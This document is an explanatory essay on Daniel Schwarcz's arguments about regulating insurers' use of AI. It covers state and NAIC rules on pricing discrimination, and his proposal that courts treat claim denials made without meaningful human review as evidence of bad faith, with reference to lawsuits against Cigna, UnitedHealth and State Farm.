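Colorado's Division of Insurance also published a draft rule on quantitative testing in 2023. It would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. A gap of five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would have led to further tests of the external data. Schwarcz's proposals need data on race that insurers rarely hold. Such estimates partly solve that problem, but they would not help with genetic data.

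Critics objected that the draft had no business necessity defence, so an insurer might have to drop data that predicted deaths. In that respect it was stricter than Schwarcz's proposal, which includes that defence. The NAIC's May 2026 list includes Colorado's governance regulation and its amendments but no testing rule.

New York relies on guidance, Circular Letter No. 7, which the Department of Financial Services issued on July 11, 2024. It covers underwriting and pricing that use external consumer data or AI. An insurer should check whether its system has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet the same business need. The letter suggests several statistical measures but doesn't require any particular one.

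These are roughly the steps of the disparate impact claim that Schwarcz wants customers to be able to bring. But in New York the insurer applies them itself and the department may review the result. The letter gives customers no right to sue.

### "Platitudes" and disclosure

On the Risky Science Podcast in 2026, Schwarcz said that states had not set out what counts as unfair discrimination when insurers use AI, and that they "fall back on platitudes" instead. He said many of the rules amount to broad principles and "governance frameworks and auditing requirements". As a result, he said, the outcome for an insurer depends heavily on who its regulators are, and a company that wants to use AI aggressively takes on legal risk and large legal bills. He was speaking about the states in general, not specifically about the model bulletin or Colorado's SB21-169. His description fits the bulletin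 fairly well, but it fits the Colorado statute less well because the statute has a standard for outcomes, though an unclear one.

He was also sceptical about disclosure. He said most consumers don't read or understand disclosures, and regulators often choose disclosure because it is cheap. He thinks it usually serves to "forestall more serious regulatory action". In life insurance, disclosure would not fix a price that depends on something society has decided insurers shouldn't consider.

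This can be reconciled with his 2020 proposal to make insurers publish data on every transaction, because different people would use the information. A customer can do little with a notice that AI helped to set a premium, whereas a researcher or a plaintiff's lawyer can use a large file of premiums and claims to show a pattern. His civil rights proposal also combined the data with a right to sue, while the customer notice that the model bulletin recommends provides neither.

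Regulators reply that the law already covers AI. The NAIC's government affairs staff write in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that insurers have the same legal duties whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. This addresses the fear that insurers could escape the law by automating, but not Schwarcz's complaint that the existing standard is unclear and may permit accurate proxies no matter who or what finds them.

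Ommen makes a better argument for the governance approach, which is that regulators need to learn what insurers are doing before they write more law. To help them do this, the NAIC has been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for examiners to ask about a system's purpose, its training data and how the insurer validated it. Twelve states were testing it in 2026, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). In September the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Regulators planned to consider a final version at their fall 2026 meeting.

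The supplement may give regulators evidence that Schwarcz says they lack. But it is not a law or a rating system, and it doesn't specify which disparities are unlawful. Insurers also want their answers to stay confidential, particularly outside formal examinations, so outsiders may learn little from it.

### A model law, or a federal one

The NAIC has been divided over whether to write a model law. Its working group on AI asked for comments in May 2025 and spent most of an August meeting on the responses, according to Mondaq. In September, Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, said it was "vitally important" to move ahead because other state bodies or the federal government would otherwise step in. He saw standard disclosures as a "logical first step" but expected the NAIC to go further eventually. Ommen thought even a disclosure law might be premature. In October, Wisconsin's commissioner,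 Nathan Houdek, described a split among the members, as Ross (2025) reported for S&P Global.

Schwarcz's warning about disclosure applies to Conway's plan. If the NAIC agrees on disclosure because it is the least controversial option, the members who opposed a model law will have less reason to accept anything more.

Insurance trade associations also call a model law premature. They said so in a letter about a separate draft, mainly on claim denials, from NCOIL, the legislators' council. They argued that one set of rules could not suit every kind of AI and every line of insurance. Schwarcz partly agrees, since he would treat life insurance and wildfire models differently, but that calls for different rules rather than delay. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, pointed out that AI changes so quickly that someone could always call regulation premature.

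The NAIC's March 2026 summary of its work on AI lists principles, surveys, the bulletin and the evaluation tool, but no model law. Mondaq reported that month that a separate working group was considering a register of vendors whose data or models directly affect consumers, though industry comments might narrow it. Registration would let regulators deal directly with the companies that build many of the models, whereas the bulletin reaches those companies only through insurers' contracts.

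Congress could limit what the states do. By June 2026, six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so while Congress stalled, according to Levy (2026) in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*. That month, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill to stop states from regulating the development of AI, according to Rozen and Shepardson (2026) in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*.

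The NAIC opposes federal pre-emption, arguing that it would weaken states' power to enforce their laws on unfair discrimination. A ban on regulating AI development might not affect rules on how insurers use models to set prices, but it could threaten a register of vendors. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also gives the states some protection, because a federal statute does not override state insurance regulation unless that statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could remove this protection by naming insurance in the bill.

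## Why does he want a human to review a claim before it is denied?

In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, Schwarcz (2026) argues that an insurer wrongs a policyholder when it denies a claim that no person has properly considered, even if the denial is correct. He wrote the essay in July 2026 for a volume honouring Kenneth Abraham, his casebook co-author. Abraham's 1986 book *Distributing Risk* treated claims handling as dangerous mainly because insurers may withhold money they owe. Schwarcz agrees, but thinks AI has made that account incomplete.

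### The incentive to refuse

Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim and loses in court generally pays only what it already owed. If the customer gives up, the insurer keeps the money. If an insurer refused 100 valid claims of $10,000 each, and 20 of the customers sued and won, it would pay $200,000 instead of $1 million, leaving aside legal costs. Customers can't easily protect themselves, because they don't know in advance how an insurer treats claims and often can't judge afterwards whether a refusal was justified.

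To remove this incentive, courts developed the law of bad faith, which lets a policyholder recover more than the benefits owed. The insurer in the example would stop profiting from its refusals once each successful suit cost it $50,000 on average. An honest mistake is not bad faith. Under one common test, the policyholder must show that the insurer's duty to pay was not "fairly debatable". Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing, or recklessly ignored that possibility.

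A growing number of state courts also recognise procedural bad faith, which concerns how the insurer handled the claim, such as a careless investigation or an unfounded accusation of fraud. But in almost every state, a policyholder must still show at least that the insurer got the coverage decision wrong. That follows from the doctrine's purpose. If the law exists to stop insurers from keeping money they owe, a careless investigation that reaches the right answer has cost the customer nothing. Schwarcz finds only a handful of exceptions. One is Washington, where the state supreme court held in 1998 that a policyholder could sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the policy did not cover the loss.

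### Three undecided lawsuits

Schwarcz's clearest evidence that software is replacing human judgement comes from health insurance. Cigna's PxDx system flags a claim when the code for the treatment doesn't match the code for the diagnosis. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files, denying more than 300,000 requests in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A mismatch doesn't prove that a treatment was unnecessary, because a patient's circumstances may justify an unusual one.

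PxDx applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data, so it is automation rather than machine learning. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Six patients are plaintiffs in that lawsuit. The judge found no genuine dispute that three of them had never had a claim go through PxDx, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent no such letter to these three, who offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six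 patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to specific plan terms entitling them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The other three patients can still argue that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law by using PxDx. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

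The second case does involve machine learning. UnitedHealthcare and Humana use a tool called nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of nursing or rehabilitation care the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company treated the prediction as a limit and disciplined employees who departed from it.

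They also allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but by the complaint's own figures only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won. Those 20 probably had stronger cases than the rest. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that patients overturned more than 80% of the denials they appealed across Medicare Advantage in 2023. The plans may well refuse too much care, but the 90% figure doesn't show that nH Predict makes more mistakes than other methods.

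A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the case continue in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reported. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, includes no judgment and no decision on whether the plaintiffs may sue as a class.

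In Huskey v. State Farm, a homeowners' insurance case filed in December 2022, Black policyholders allege that State Farm's fraud-screening software relied on proxies for race, so that Black customers faced more paperwork and longer delays. They base this on a large survey of policyholders in the Midwest, according to Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm’s AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*. In September 2023 the judge dismissed some of their claims but kept one under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The judge also rejected, for the time being, State Farm's argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the suit.

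Five months later, a magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026. Even if the plaintiffs prove everything they allege, they will have shown biased scrutiny, which human staff could have carried out. They will not have shown that State Farm denied a claim without human review.

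Schwarcz accepts that there is less evidence of automated denials in property and car insurance. Those insurers generally say that trained adjusters make any decision to refuse a claim, and that they fully automate only simple approvals. Lemonade, an online insurer, reported that software alone handled about 55% of its claim approvals by the end of 2025. Senior claims staff have told Insurance Insider that they are wary of automated denials. Schwarcz replies that insurers disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether adjusters really make these decisions. For these kinds of insurance, his proposal mostly guards against automated denials that may come later.

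### The harm in a correct denial

Suppose a policy excludes flood damage, a customer claims for a flood, and software rejects the claim without anyone reading it. Schwarcz thinks the insurer has harmed her in three ways, even though it owed her nothing. It harmed her dignity by judging her without treating her loss as worth a person's attention. It gave her no real voice, because she could upload documents but nobody was there to understand what they meant to her and respond. It also damaged its relationship with her, because insurers sell a promise of protection, and customers call on it after a fire, an illness or an accident, when they are most sensitive to how others treat them. Secrecy makes all three harms worse, since a customer can't answer a decision if she doesn't know how the insurer reached it.

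Schwarcz draws on research into procedural justice, especially by the psychologist Tom Tyler. People care about fair process separately from whether they win, and they accept an unfavourable result more readily when they think the process was fair. Researchers have found this effect in courts, workplaces, schools and encounters with the police. People judge fairness by whether they could speak and whether the decision-maker treated them with respect, was neutral and seemed to have trustworthy motives. Schwarcz also cites a 2025 experiment by Anna Fine and colleagues, in which people rated court decisions as less fair and legitimate the more the judge relied on AI.

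These findings are about what people perceive, so they support his argument best where customers know or suspect that software made the decision. Randall Rentsch, one of the Cigna plaintiffs, says he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, about five years after Cigna denied his claim. His complaint also says that his denial letter mentioned PxDx, and the judge noted the tension. Schwarcz would answer that the insult occurs at the moment of denial, and that not knowing whether a person looked at the claim is also a harm. The first point is a moral claim that psychological research can't establish.

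One objection is that human adjusters are also often biased and rushed. Schwarcz concedes that customers may not expect much neutrality from them. But an adjuster can listen to the customer, explain the decision and try to be fair, and insurers routinely instruct adjusters to do so. This answer is more convincing for a house fire than for a medical bill, because a doctor who checks a mismatch between two codes may never speak to the patient.

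Attitudes to machines may also change. Schwarcz notes that millions of people turn to chatbots for emotional support and that many report feeling understood. He thinks a coverage decision is different, because someone who consults an AI therapist keeps control of her own life, while an insurer exercises power over what she is entitled to, at a time she did not choose. That is a reason to want someone accountable for the decision, though claimants may still come to feel heard by a machine.

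### A reviewer who comes second

Cigna's doctors might have satisfied a rule that required only a human signature. Schwarcz gives three psychological reasons why a person who checks an algorithm's answer protects customers less than one who decides first. First, the reviewer's own estimate shifts towards the algorithm's answer, even when the reviewer tries to discount it (anchoring). Second, agreeing is easier, because a reviewer who overrides the software has to find reasons, take responsibility and often write an explanation. Third, people who supervise automated systems trust them too much and catch fewer errors than they would working alone (automation bias). Insurers can make these problems worse with speed targets, or with discipline of the kind the nH Predict plaintiffs allege.

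Schwarcz also concedes that AI may be more accurate than people at some tasks, such as assessing coverage or spotting fraud. He cites a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues for the finding that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone, which he attributes to reviewers mistakenly rejecting correct answers. Since reviewers may also accept the software's mistakes in other cases, it is hard to predict whether human review would make denials more accurate. His case for it therefore has to rest mainly on fair treatment.

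Schwarcz suggests letting software approve a claim in full by itself, but having a person examine any proposed denial or reduction. This would keep the fast payments that insurers cite as a benefit of AI. It would also limit the damage from poor reviewers. A reviewer who wrongly overruled the software would cause the insurer to pay a claim it didn't owe, which raises costs, but would not deprive a customer of money the software had approved. Schwarcz said on the Risky Science Podcast that some insurers already work this way because they are unsure what the law allows.

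### What courts could do

Schwarcz wants courts to treat heavily automated denials as "powerful evidence of procedural bad faith", and leaves each state to fit this into its own doctrine. In a state that requires recklessness, a court could presume the insurer was reckless if it denied a claim without meaningful human review, unless the insurer showed otherwise. The policyholder would still have to prove that the denial was wrong. A bolder state could follow Washington State and let policyholders sue for bad faith even when the denial was correct. Only the second approach would help the customer with the flood claim. Schwarcz doesn't explain how a court should calculate damages for her injury when the insurer owed her nothing under the policy, and insurers' costs would depend heavily on that.

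Schwarcz trusts competition to discipline prices, but not claims handling. Customers who dislike automated denials could in theory choose another insurer, and those who don't mind could pay less, but buyers can't see how an insurer uses AI and find it hard to imagine a future claim. An insurer that treats customers badly also damages trust in insurance generally, and part of that harm falls on its rivals. People who distrust insurers may buy too little cover or pursue hopeless disputes. He adds that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper policies with fully automated decisions, which suggests that insurers don't expect customers to want them.

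He accepts that the change would probably raise premiums, or stop them from falling as far as they might. It would also make class actions easier. In an ordinary bad faith case, each customer's facts differ, but everyone whose claim went through the same software can ask what the reviewers did and how often the system was wrong. (The Cigna case shows a practical limit, since half the named plaintiffs turned out not to belong to the group.) Courts would find it harder to dismiss such cases early, and insurers might settle even when their review was genuine. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer already advise policyholders to seek an insurer's AI training data, because software that optimises payouts may support a bad faith claim.

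The hardest problem is defining meaningful review. Schwarcz calls it "a quality of cognition, not of procedure", so a court can observe only imperfect signs of it. If the law set a minimum time, reviewers could simply wait until it had passed. A rule requiring them to open the whole file wouldn't make them read it, and generative AI can write the notes that document a review. A low rate of overrides could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers are afraid to disagree with it. Schwarcz suggests that courts begin with extreme cases, in which reviewers lacked the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and work out the rest gradually. He prefers judges to insurance regulators for this, partly because regulators have few resources and often concentrate on solvency.

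### State laws and employers' plans

Several state legislatures have acted on health insurance without waiting for the courts. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025, and Nebraska and Texas passed laws the same year. Schwarcz describes the three laws as requiring human physicians to make certain coverage decisions. A Washington law signed in March 2026 allows AI to approve a request for treatment in advance but not to deny one without a health professional's review. Such laws were in force or pending in at least nine states when he spoke to USA Today, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Daniel Schwarcz Quoted by USA Today About Use of AI*.

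He doubts that laws requiring human review will achieve much, because most of those he has seen require a human to sign off without saying what that involves. He said people tend to become "a little lazy" over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. None of the state laws he discusses in the essay specifies how long reviewers must spend or what they must read, and none protects reviewers who disagree with the software.

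Federal regulators left the same gap. Their 2023 rule for Medicare Advantage requires insurers to consider the individual patient and to have a physician or other suitable professional review denials based on medical necessity. Later guidance added that an algorithm can't be the only basis for a decision. Schwarcz thinks Cigna's 1.2-second reviews might technically satisfy that standard.

The state laws also don't apply to "self-insured" plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and often hires an insurer to administer the plan. Only the federal government can regulate these plans, because of ERISA, the federal employee benefits statute. ERISA limits Schwarcz's own proposal even more, because the Supreme Court has held that the statute displaces state bad faith claims over employers' benefit plans, including those that buy coverage from an insurer. More than 150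 million Americans get health coverage through an employer. If software wrongly denies their claims, they can sue for the benefits due but can't get damages for how the insurer handled the claim.

His doctrine could therefore apply mainly to property and car insurance, individual health policies, and life and disability cover bought outside work. He acknowledges that this leaves out employers' plans, where the evidence of automated denials is clearest. The Cigna plaintiffs belong to such plans and have to rely largely on ERISA. Schwarcz says only Congress or federal regulators can provide a remedy for people like them.
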